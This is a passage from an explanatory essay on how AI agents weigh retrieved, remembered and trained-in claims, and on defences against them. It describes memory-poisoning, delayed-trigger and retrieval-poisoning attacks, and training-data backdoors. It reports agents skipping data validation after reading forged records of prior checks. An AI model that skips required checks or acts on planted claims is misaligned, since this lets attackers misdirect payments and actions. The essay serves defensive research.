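(SPI with impossible statistics − SPI with none) / (SPI with valid statistics − SPI with none) ≈ 0.74

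Impossible statistics should add nothing, so this figure should be zero or less.

The results differed between scenarios, which the average doesn't show. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of all the sources' influence, which would be 25% if the model weighted them equally. In the customer scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the analyst a 60% share with no statistics, 60% with impossible ones and 72% with valid ones, so the impossible figures did not increase the analyst's influence. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did much the same. But in the disease scenario, all six models gave the analyst more influence with an impossible correlation of 0.97 than with a valid one of 0.71, presumably because a higher correlation looks like a better result.

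Models often trusted the analyst even after noticing the problem. In the customer scenario, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the impossible range in 12% to 29% of runs, but still endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of those runs. In the other two scenarios, they questioned the statistics in at most 6.3% of runs.

The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on two of the open models. Probes trained on one scenario and tested on another scored 0.83 and 0.92 at detecting whether the analyst's method suited the task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes for whether the statistics were possible scored 0.52 and 0.56. When the models read the analyst's message alone, the equivalent scores averaged 0.87 and 0.88. However, the signal for an impossible correlation ran in the opposite direction to the other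 two, so those averages count a probe that gets every answer backwards as a success. The models seem to have represented each flaw separately, without a general representation of impossible statistics.

Pradhan and Goley also tried adding instructions. Advice to think critically had almost no effect. The table shows the index under two instructions that were more specific, first for impossible statistics and then for valid ones.

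| Model | No added instruction | "Verify the statistics" | Checklist naming the exact flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
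| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |

The researchers describe the result as blanket scepticism, because the models whose trust in impossible statistics clearly fell also trusted valid ones less. I think their figures are slightly more encouraging. With the checklist, valid statistics influenced all six models more than impossible ones did, by 0.11 to 0.28, whereas the gap was at most 0.10 with no added instruction. But a developer would have to know the flaw in advance to write such a checklist, and it made two of the models trust the impossible statistics more. Newer models may do better.

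Even a perfect check of this kind would do little against the supplier's email. The line about changing banks contains no figures that could conflict, and it makes the new account number seem more coherent.

### When a document contradicts the model's training

A retrieved document can also contradict something the model learned in training, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. Studies disagree about whether models then follow the document or their training, partly because the studies create the conflict in different ways. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct names in passages with wrong ones, and models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes later work that attributed this to the crude substitutions. In that work,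 leading models readily accepted contrary evidence when it was coherent and convincing.

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues write that models keep their trained answer on facts they are confident about and defer to the text on less familiar ones. An attacker would therefore be more likely to succeed with a false claim about an obscure supplier than with one about the capital of France.

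The tendency to follow the text can be very strong. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 500 questions that people often get wrong and supplied the most common misconception as the only retrieved document. With ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, only 15.0% of the answers were correct. They didn't ask the same questions without a document, so we can't tell how much of the failure the misconception caused.

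They then had the model check for a conflict in five steps. It states the answer the document implies, states its own answer, compares the two, picks out the premise that causes any disagreement, and decides. This raised accuracy on the misconceptions to 62.0%. In a larger test with altered documents, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1%, but with the original documents accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.2%. If a share *f* of documents is false, the procedure pays off only when

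15.1 f > 17.7 (1 − f),

which means that more than 54% of the documents would have to be false. Part of the reason may be that the model's own knowledge was a poor standard to check against. Without any document, it answered only 44.7% of the questions correctly.

The written steps may not determine the answer. When Chen and colleagues inserted a line telling the model to trust the document because no conflict existed, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The accuracy of Claude models barely changed, although the procedure had improved it by 2 to 5 points. A developer who reads a sensible conflict check in a model's output therefore can't assume the model relied on it.

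An agent that can't settle a conflict could at least tell the user about it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4, on questions that every model could already answer. Given a document supporting a wrong answer, the models mentioned the conflict in only about a third of their responses. Models that mentioned it were much more likely to keep the right answer. Most responses that adopted the false answer didn't mention the conflict, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed it out and adopted the false answer anyway.

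In the Gemini model and the two open models, the conflict appeared more often in the reasoning than in the answer to the user. The psychology documents misled models the most and drew the fewest warnings.

Training is one way to shift the balance. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* describes a method that rewards models for using their own knowledge to resist wrong documents while still relying on helpful ones.

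Wording also affects whether a model accepts a false claim. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested 18 open models on false beliefs worded in 19 ways. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", a formal tone and appeals to authority were among the most persuasive. Weak claims, such as that London "might be" the capital, were among the least. The researchers classify presuppositions separately, and their summary of the results doesn't list them among the most or least persuasive wordings. But "remember that" and "don't forget that", which they use as examples of commands, also take the claim for granted, so some of the commands' effect may come from presupposition. The researchers presented the claims as a user's beliefs, so wording might have a different effect in a retrieved document.

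None of this helps the agent check the supplier's bank account details, because the model learned nothing in training to compare them with. The agent has to look for other evidence.

### Five pages or five copies

Agreement between documents is strong evidence only if the documents are independent. Suppose an agent thinks a claim is 10% likely, so the odds are 1 to 9. It then finds a page supporting the claim, and such a page is three times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. With *k* independent pages,

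odds afterwards = (1/9) × 3ᵏ.

One page raises the probability to 25%, two raise it to 50%, three to 75% and four to 90%. Five pages multiply the odds by 243 and raise the probability to about 96%.

Now suppose that four of the five pages copied the first. Once the agent has seen the original, the copies don't change the odds, because they would exist whether or not the claim was true. The probability stays at 25%, but an agent that treated all five pages as independent would put it at 96%. Even 25% would be too high if a thief wrote the original, because a thief would publish the claim whether or not it was true.

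Models often give copies too much weight. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models up to ten documents that opposed their initial answer to a controversial yes-or-no question. Distinct documents changed the answer 63% to 68% of the time, compared with 70% to 77% for paraphrases of a single document. Distinct documents worked better when there were one or two, but paraphrases worked better as the number grew. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Naphade's automatic judges had rated three quarters of the collection's documents as weak. A set of distinct documents could mix good arguments with poor ones, while paraphrases would repeat the same argument.

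Contrary evidence reduced the problem for Llama-3.1-70B. When it started with one document on each side, adding paraphrases had less effect than adding distinct documents, though this didn't hold consistently for smaller models. When asked which document would change its decision most if removed, Llama-3.1-70B named the right one for only 26% of questions.

Some models do discount repetition. *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared five routes to one study with five routes to five different studies, with the evidence worded identically. The table shows how much each arrangement changed each model's confidence in a claim, in percentage points.

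| Model | Four more routes to the same study | Five studies instead of one, with five routes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +7.5 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.9 | +6.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | −4.5 | +8.0 |

Qwen3-4B responded to repetition and almost ignored new sources, while the other two models did the opposite. But Qwen3-8B gave the number of separate sources as five when there was only one, even as its confidence fell. Counting sources and weighing them therefore seem to be different abilities.

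The way a program formats documents also changes how much weight a model gives them. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, presented a passage from one source either as one record or as four, with the same words in the same order. Splitting it made four small models 10 to 33 percentage points more likely to favour the answer it supported. When the researchers matched the two layouts in length and number of records, the effect shrank to between 1 and 13 points. A developer who cuts long pages into pieces may therefore be giving them extra weight.

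The obvious remedy is to group copies before the model sees them, but the text alone doesn't always show which documents are copies. Liu and colleagues tested grouping on four pages in different styles, all written from the same advertising brief. Programs that look for shared wording failed to link the pages, while one that compares meaning linked them. But honest, independent reports of the same fact can also be very similar in meaning. Liu and colleagues prove that if the same text could have come from different sets of origins, no program that reads only the text can always identify the right set. An agent faces the same limit when its search results would be identical whether there was one reservation or two.

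For the invoice agent, the email, the attached invoice and a new page on a website the thief controls would all come from the thief. A call to a phone number already on file would reach a separate source.

### Filtering out contradictions

Developers can compare documents before the model writes an answer. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a claim graph, a network of claims whose links show which ones support or contradict each other. It treats every sentence as a claim and pairs sentences that share enough words and come from different documents. A small language model then estimates whether one sentence in each pair supports or contradicts the other. MIRAGE also searches for evidence against the leading claims.

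Next it looks for a set of claims, S, that is well supported and consistent, by making this total as large as it can:

F(S) = Σ s(c) + Σ (w_supp − w_contr)

The first sum covers the claims in the set, and the second covers the links between them. The score s(c) rises with the number of claims that support c, and depends less on the website's quality and the claim's search ranking. The weights w_supp and w_contr measure how strongly two claims support or contradict each other. MIRAGE starts with all the claims and keeps removing claims when doing so raises the total. If the remaining claims still contradict one another too much, or come from too few websites, MIRAGE discards the documents and has the model answer from its own knowledge.

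Coherence checking worked well in Eletter and colleagues' tests. When half the passages contained errors, GPT-4o-mini's average factuality score was 53.9 with ordinary retrieval and 83.4 with MIRAGE. When all the passages contained errors, the scores were 39.9 and 78.0. But the model scored 75.9 without any passages, so most of the improvement in the second case came from ignoring them, which doesn't help when only the passages could contain the answer.

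The errors were also unusually easy to detect by comparing passages. The researchers had a model alter passages one at a time, without coordinating the changes, so the false passages often contradicted each other. They acknowledge that coordinated misinformation repeated across sources may look trustworthy.

A small example shows why. Suppose four pages repeat a lie and a fifth tells the truth. Give each link a weight of 0.9, and let s(c) be the natural logarithm of 1 plus the number of supporting claims, leaving out website quality and search ranking. The true claim has no support and four contradictions, so removing it raises the total by 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. Removing one copy of the lie would *lower* the total by

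ln 4 + 3 × 0.9 − 0.9 ≈ 3.2.

MIRAGE would therefore remove the true claim. No contradictions would remain, and if the four pages were on enough different websites, MIRAGE would pass the lie to the model as verified. Only the extra search for contrary evidence could still prevent this.

In 2024, Xiang and colleagues proposed an older approach, RobustRAG. It has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers, so a false document can influence only the answer drawn from it. If the program takes a majority vote and every accurate document yields the right answer, an attacker must control at least half of the documents to stop the right answer from winning. In Eletter and colleagues' tests with half the passages altered, RobustRAG beat ordinary retrieval on all four sets of questions with Qwen3-8B, but on only one with GPT-4o-mini.

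Answering from each document separately fails when no accurate document contains the whole answer. In the supplier task from *DRNOISE*, none of the accurate records would be enough to answer the question alone, so the only answer would come from the false summary.

Another method judges sources by how well they agree with each other. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* proposes breaking a draft summary into claims, finding each source's position on every claim, and rewarding sources for informative agreement with others. The method then removes unreliable sources and rewrites the summary. Such agreement is useful only if enough of the sources are honest and independent.

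### What extracting presuppositions would add

All these comparisons depend on identifying the claims first, and a program may miss a claim that a sentence only presupposes, as it may in fact-checking. The request "Use the reference issued when we changed banks" presupposes that the supplier changed banks, but MIRAGE might not compare it with the right record. To choose pairs, MIRAGE divides the number of words two sentences share by the number of different words in the shorter one. If the company's records include "The supplier banks with Northbank", the request shares two of that sentence's five words and scores 0.40. Extracting the presupposition first, as "The supplier changed banks", would raise the score to 0.75.

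Extraction would also give the agent a neutral question to investigate, whether the supplier has changed banks, in the form Roy Dipta and Ferraro recommend. The agent could then count the independent sources that support the change. Without this step, it might find several pages that mention the new bank in passing and treat each mention as background, when all of them came from the thief.

Extraction alone wouldn't expose the lie, because the company's records may be out of date. "The supplier banks with Northbank" and "The supplier changed banks" can both be true if the first was written before the change, so a program that looked only for contradictions would find none.

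The program therefore needs to distinguish a claim that nothing contradicts from one that an independent source supports. It should report the change of banks as unconfirmed because only the email mentions it.

Nobody seems to have tested a claim graph with this extra step. The program would also need a way to choose which presuppositions to check, because an agent that tried to confirm that the supplier exists, has a bank and issues references would waste effort on claims that don't affect the payment.

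## What happens when a false claim is stored in memory or training data?

A false claim that an agent saves can mislead it long after the original email is gone, and it often comes back without any sign of who made it. Suppose the invoice agent reads "Use the reference issued when we changed banks" on a day when it has nothing to pay. The supposed change of banks could still end up in the agent's notes, in a document collection that the whole company searches, or in the text used to train a later model.

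| Store | Who can write to it | How the claim loses its source | When it returns | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's long-term memory | Anyone whose text the agent reads and takes notes on | A summary leaves out the sender | When a later task resembles the note | Delete the note and everything the agent derived from it |
| Document collection | Anyone who can add a document or publish a page that the collection copies | Software cuts documents into passages and may drop the author and date | When a question resembles the passage | Delete the document and all its passages |
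| Training set | Anyone who publishes text that a developer collects | Training turns the text into small changes to the model's weights | Whenever a prompt touches on the subject | Retrain without the text, or train the model to reject the claim |

### How "the supplier says X" becomes "X"

A model can read only so much text at once, so a long-running agent needs a separate memory. After each session, a memory program picks out what seems worth keeping and saves a shortened version. It later adds the relevant notes to the prompt. When shortening the text, the program can easily drop words such as "apparently" or "according to the email" because the note still makes sense without them.

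Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this with two memory products, mem0 and LangMem. Given a tentative remark that someone called Alice had been promoted to admin, both products stored her admin status as plain fact in all ten runs, while a store that kept the original words never did. An agent that used mem0's version then granted every request that an admin could make, although Alice was only allowed to view files.

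Kwon also gave five models the same false claim in different wordings, without a memory product. The models granted 81% of requests both when the claim was a flat statement and when it cited a forged "system of record". Adding "a user states" made little difference to four of the five. They granted 0% to 40% when the claim was that Alice was "probably" an admin, and at most 1% when it was that her status was "recorded but never verified". The scenarios were few and artificial, so the exact percentages mean little, but the confidence of the wording clearly affected the models more than the claim's source did. The memory products had removed the hedge that made the models less likely to grant requests.

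This can happen without an attacker. When Alice had been an admin but lost the role in a session the agent never saw, the old note stayed in memory with nothing marking it as out of date. Agents then granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

Kwon didn't test presuppositions, but a memory program would probably treat them much the same way. To store the claim implied by "when we changed banks", it has to write something like "The supplier changed banks." Extracting the presupposition would help an agent check the claim, but here it turns an unchecked claim into an assertion in the agent's own notes.

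*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes a program that compares each new memory with its source. Lost attribution accounted for 55% of the faulty memories drawn from conversational hearsay and 7% of those drawn from business email. The program's word lists found 94% of negations in text they had not been tuned on, but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions, because there is no complete list of ways to attribute a statement to someone else.

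Preventing the loss may be easier than detecting it. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two forms, with the source and certainty either in labelled fields or in brackets after the claim, and had models compress them severely. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the claim's uncertain status 30.3% of the time with fields and 14.4% with brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed version longer didn't help. Even with fields, the models often lost the uncertain status, so a program should keep the source outside the text that the model can rewrite.

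### Forged records of the agent's own work

An attacker can forge notes about what the agent itself has done, as well as claims about the outside world, such as a note about a supplier. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, using an agent that must validate patients' data before importing it into a hospital database. They planted three records stating that another system had already validated the data, then ten more that cited the earlier forgeries as precedent.

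An attack counted as successful only if the agent behaved safely with an empty memory and unsafely with the forged one. The health-records agent skipped validation in all 50 trials with each of three older models. A question-answering agent and a shopping agent skipped their checks less often, in 52% and 48% of trials, probably because they had other evidence available when they decided.

These records lead the agent to assume the check has been done, without any instruction to skip it. The forged inspection record in Choi and colleagues' attack on coding agents works the same way.

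A-MemGuard, an existing defence that looks for memories disagreeing with the majority, didn't protect the health-records agent at all, because the forgeries had become the majority. Karamchandani and colleagues' own defence, SENTINEL, looks for signs of forgery, such as a record that cites more past runs than the memory contains. It cut the attack's success rates to 0% for the health-records and shopping agents and 6% for the question-answering agent, and it rejected none of 326 genuine records. But they had based some of its warning signs on the attack's own templates, and it gave no significant protection when they paraphrased the forgeries.

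The attack also assumes that the attacker can write directly to the agent's memory, for instance through a compromised plugin. An attacker who can only send email would first have to get the agent to save the forged record. Direct access let the researchers label each forgery as the agent's own verified work, so a check of the stated source found nothing wrong.

### Attacks that wait

A false claim can also cause harm in a later session, when the user asks for something harmless. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied these delayed attacks in *Plant, Persist, Trigger* by testing seven models on 1,896 simulated cases. In most cases, the agent read the planted text during one request, then received an ordinary second request that could activate it. The text stayed in the conversation history, in long-term memory or in a "skill", a set of instructions that the agent saves for reuse. For comparison,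 some cases allowed the attack to work immediately. The table shows average success rates across the seven models.

| What the attacker planted | Immediate attack | Conversation history | Long-term memory | Saved skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command for later | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| A command to get missing details from the user first | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False information | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

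False information did the most harm in all three stores. It misled GPT-5.4 0.7% of the time in the immediate test but 51.3% of the time when it remained in the conversation history. In one case, a user asked an agent to remove a discontinued product that it had saved earlier, and the agent deleted a different product because the attacker had supplied the product number. The invoice agent would make the same mistake if it paid the right supplier using the wrong account number. Li and colleagues used a different template for each combination of attack and store, so wording could account for some of the differences.

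An attack that fails the first time may still succeed later. When false information had reached Qwen3.5-Plus's memory, the next request triggered the attack in 60.7% of cases. One more request in a new session triggered it in most of the remaining cases, raising the total to 94.3%.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether an agent saves, retrieves and uses a false memory. They hid text in documents to make an assistant save a fabricated fact about its user. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false preferences and beliefs when it controlled its own memory, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. For memories meant to affect an agent's actions, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%.

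A memory manager retrieved the false memories at least 90% of the time in later conversations on a related subject, but at most 18% of the time on unrelated subjects. When agents on related tasks were given the false memory, they acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Across all stages, from saving the memory to acting on it, 3.0% to 66.0% of these attacks on agents' actions succeeded. The low end is 3.0% because some models rarely save such memories, since even Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on 60% of those it retrieved.

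Deleting a false note from memory may not be enough, because the agent may already have saved other notes based on it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one harmful instruction in a tool result and tracked it through five memory systems as an agent did other tasks. Sometimes the agent obeyed the instruction and saved a record of having done so, which became a second harmful note. When the researchers optimised the instruction's wording, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved harmful material retrieved at least one note created this way. For example, an agent tricked into paying a thief could later find both the original false claim and a record of the payment that seemed to confirm it. Filling the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations beforehand weakened the attack in every system but stopped later harm in only one.

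Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. Pulipaka and colleagues also took attacks that had worked in their earlier tests and tried them on the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. They planted the memory in 22 to 24 of 25 attempts on each. SpAIware, an earlier research demonstration, had shown that outside text could write to ChatGPT's memory. In February 2026, Microsoft's security team reported what seem to be genuine attempts rather than research tests. Companies had hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling assistants to remember the companies as trusted sources. The report doesn't establish how often this changed what an assistant recommended. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) cites incidents in which false information misled Meta's customer support agents, but doesn't describe them as attacks on memory.

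### Searching a poisoned collection

One false document in a shared collection can reach every agent that searches it. PoisonedRAG, a well-known early attack, planted texts designed to make the search engine return them for a chosen question and to lead the model to the wrong answer. Karunanidhi (2026) reports in *Utility Under Attack* that the attack succeeded about 90% of the time with five planted texts per question.

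Karunanidhi shows that an attacker doesn't need to optimise the text. The test used a searchable memory of past conversations, which works like a document collection. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short, ordinary-looking exchanges that stated a wrong answer. These made up 1.2% of the memory but reduced the share of correct answers from 85.0% to 30.0%. A screening program rejected none of the 360 false entries, although it caught 83.2% of planted commands in another test.

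The system also ranked entries by source. Leaving out some smaller terms, an entry's score was

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust,

where similarity measures how closely the entry matches the question, and trust was 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside text. The true entry therefore ranks above the false one only if the false one's advantage in similarity is less than

0.7 × w_t / w_s.

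With the product's default weights (w_t = 0.15, w_s = 0.60), this limit is 0.175. The false entries were worded like the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the source ranking had no significant effect. Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 raised the limit to 0.544 and the share of correct answers to 47.5%.

But the stronger weighting also suppressed true information from outside. When Karunanidhi planted nothing false and marked the entries containing the right answers as untrusted, the weighting cut accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2%. It would also suppress an honest supplier's notice that it has changed banks. Karunanidhi, who works on the product, concludes that no fixed weight is suitable and proposes limiting the number of retrieved entries from untrusted sources. Nobody has tested that limit, and it would still let in a few false entries, which could matter because one false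 document caused nearly all the damage in Zhu and colleagues' study of research agents.

### How few training documents are enough

A trained model is the hardest of the three stores to clean, because no single part of it holds the claim or a record of its source. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that an attacker needs few documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack was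 unreliable.

If about 250 documents are always enough, the share of the training data an attacker must control shrinks as the training set grows. People had often assumed that this share was fixed, which would make larger training sets safer. The experiments stopped at models with 13 billion parameters and tested simple behaviours, so they don't show that the number stays constant for the largest models or for more complex harm.

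A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a strange phrase doesn't teach it a false claim about the world. Ordinary training text also never contradicts the backdoor, because the trigger doesn't appear in it. A false claim about a famous person could take far more than 250 documents to establish, because the training data also contains many true statements about that person. It might contain nothing that contradicts a false claim about where a small supplier banks.

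In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues found that replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation made models more likely to produce harmful medical content, yet those models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues trained existing models on synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true. The models often used the claim much as they used real knowledge, though the training worked less well for claims that contradicted basic facts about the world.

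### Can training teach a model whom to believe?

Models can learn a form of source vigilance from their training data. In *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained models on statements about who certain invented names referred to. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. The training data also contained questions and answers that agreed with the statements under one tag (the reliable one) and contradicted those under the other. The researchers then trained the models on new tagged statements without any questions. The models absorbed more of the new statements with the reliable tag than of those with the other, although nothing in the second round showed that the former were true.

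Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar effect in 2024. When useful facts were mixed with a lot of junk text, small models stored far fewer of the facts. Putting the source website's name at the start of each document reversed much of that loss, even though nobody had told the models which websites were good. A developer could use such tags to help a model learn less from unreliable pages, as long as the developer's own software attached them, so that an attacker couldn't put a reliable site's tag on their own page.

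Models can also learn claims that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained models on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. Some of the models could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, though this was unreliable, especially in smaller models. Even if a filter removed every sentence stating a false claim, a model might therefore still learn the claim from the remaining text. Recovering a presupposition is much easier than working out a location from distances, so models probably learn presupposed claims too. Nobody seems to have measured whether they learn them more or less readily than asserted ones.

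### Keeping watch over stored claims

Filtering is a form of content vigilance, and it works best when the filter can compare a claim with a reference. Alber and colleagues checked models' output against a database of medical knowledge and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. No such database covers details such as a supplier's bank account. Filters that look for commands can stop some attacks on memory, but attackers adapt. One set of protective instructions cut the share of false preferences and beliefs saved by Kimi K2.6 to 6.2%, but the share rose to 64.6% when Pulipaka and colleagues optimised the attack against those instructions. The best of the three defences that Li and colleagues tried checked both incoming text and proposed memories, and it cut the average attack success rate from 31.8% to 16.4%.

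Saving less to memory would leave less to poison, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that the eager saving and retrieval that make agents vulnerable also help them with long tasks.

Source tags are more promising, provided that rewriting can't remove them. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways an agent can lose track of a claim's untrusted origin: the agent summarises the claim in its own words, a trusted tool repeats it, or several planted texts agree. In Louck's defence, the program labels a claim with its origin when the agent first saves it, and everything derived from the claim inherits that label, even in later sessions. A payment that depends on an untrusted memory can go ahead only if two independent trusted sources confirm the details or the user approves that exact payment.

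In tests on eight models, none of these disguised attacks succeeded against Louck's defence, while 47% to 68% succeeded against versions of three other kinds of defence. Louck's defence still allowed every legitimate action that had enough confirmation. The result depends on the program recording the right origin. The defence covers only actions, so a false memory can still distort an agent's answers.

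*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes a related rule:

trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content).

Under this rule, confident wording can't raise a stranger's claim above the level of trust that the stranger has earned.

An expiry date limits how long a false claim can do harm. It would also remove honest claims that have gone out of date, such as Alice's old role. But the passage of time alone is weak protection. When Li and colleagues put other requests between the false information and the request that used it, 20 interactions in all, the attack's success rate for saved skills fell only from 68.5% to 63.1%. A thief may need the false account number to last only until the next payment, and an expiry date short enough to prevent that would also delete most of what makes memory useful.

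Quarantine means storing a claim where the agent can't act on it until someone confirms it. The security company Forcepoint proposes a version of this, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. Its design saves each memory with its source and a risk score, gives extra weight to payment details, and holds any memory that contradicts an existing one until the user confirms it. The contradiction check would catch a new account number for a known supplier, but not the first account number from a new supplier, because there would be no earlier one to contradict.

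The agent's last chance to catch a false claim is when it recalls it. A warning on the memory is not enough by itself. In Kwon's tests of access requests, an "unverified" label reduced wrong decisions in some models more than in others, and in some it had no effect. Telling the models to distrust the memory made them refer every request to a person, even when the memory was right. When three of the models could also look up Alice's role in a staff directory that was always correct, they made the right decision every time. The invoice agent could check its notes against the supplier records in the same way, but only if nobody had updated those records from the notes. If the agent had already copied the new account number into the records, the lookup would return the thief's number.

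## How suspicious should an agent be, and what rule should it follow?

An agent should base its suspicion on what it is about to do. When a mistake would be easy to undo, it can accept most of what it reads. Before it relies on a stranger's claim to take an action that could do serious harm or can't be undone, it needs confirmation from a source the stranger doesn't control. Checking everything equally hard is a bad policy, because true assumptions far outnumber false ones and current models reject many of the true ones.

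### The cost of checking everything

In *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (August 2026), Shenran Wang, Vered Shwartz and Hila Gonen compared plain answering with several ways of catching false presuppositions in users' questions, such as having the model list a question's presuppositions and check each one. In almost every comparison, the methods that caught more false presuppositions did worse on questions without any, because the models "corrected" users who were right.

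To estimate the effect in everyday use, the researchers read 100 real questions that people had put to chatbots and found a false presupposition in about 13. They then weighted their scores, which ran from 1 to 5, to match:

overall score = 0.13 × score on flawed questions + 0.87 × score on sound questions.

Plain answering was the best method by this measure. To beat it, a checking method would have to gain about 6.7 points on flawed questions for every point it lost on sound ones, and none did. The weighting is rough because it rests on a sample of 100, which is consistent with a true share of flawed questions from about 8% to 21%. It also treats a missed falsehood as no worse than a needless correction, which is reasonable for trivia but not when an agent is making payments.

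The models were weakest at judging the presuppositions, even when the researchers supplied them. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93.7% of false presuppositions about general facts, but also 23.7% of true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false ones and 69% of the true ones. Reasoning sometimes made this worse. When the model checked general facts against four retrieved passages, turning reasoning on cut the share of true presuppositions it accepted from 67.7% to 53.0%. The researchers conclude that models reject whatever they can't prove. However, the models could answer only "true" or "false", not "unconfirmed".

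False alarms matter so much because most presuppositions are true. Suppose that 2% of the presuppositions an agent meets are false, and that a checker catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 presuppositions, 20 are false and the checker flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 true ones. Only 18 of its 116 alarms are right, or about 16%. In general,

share of alarms that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

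where p is the share of presuppositions that are false, d the share of false ones the checker catches, and f the share of true ones it wrongly flags. The table applies this to the imaginary checker and to three measured results.

| Checker | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Alarms that are right if 2% of claims are false | If 13% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary checker | 90% | 10% | 16% | 57% |
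| Gemini 3 Flash with web search, general facts | 93.7% | 23.7% | 7% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with web search, cancer | 96.0% | 69.0% | 3% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with all documents, general facts | 97.3% | 90.7% | 2% | 14% |

An alarm from Qwen is almost uninformative because the model flags nearly everything. The 13% column overstates how well all four checkers perform, because it uses the share of *questions* with a false presupposition, and one question usually has several presuppositions.

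A developer can improve these odds without improving the checker by using it only where false claims are more common. For example, the invoice agent could check only emails whose account number differs from the company's records. If 20% of the claims in those emails were false, the imaginary checker's alarms would be right 69% of the time.

The agent's response to an alarm also matters. If the agent refuses every flagged request, it turns away 98 honest ones to stop 18 false ones. If an alarm only leads to a telephone call, 98 unnecessary calls may be acceptable. But people get tired of false alarms. OpenAI (2025) warns in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, that asking users to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of approving everything.

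### Telling a correction from pressure

A warning to be careful tends to make a model more stubborn without making it a better judge. *Correction or Manipulation?*, by Nardine Basta and colleagues (October 2026), separates the two with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty. The researchers had simulated users dispute the answers of seven models, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. Let H be the share of conversations in which a model gives in to a user who is right, and F the share in which it gives in to one who is wrong. Then

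d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first quantity, d′, measures how well the model discriminates between right and wrong users. The second, c, measures its general reluctance to give in.

Suppose an agent gives in to 80% of users who are right and 20% of those who are wrong. Its d′ is 1.68 and its c is 0. After a stern warning, it gives in to 50% of users who are right and 5% of those who are wrong. The agent now looks much safer, but its d′ has barely changed, at 1.64, while its c has risen to 0.82.

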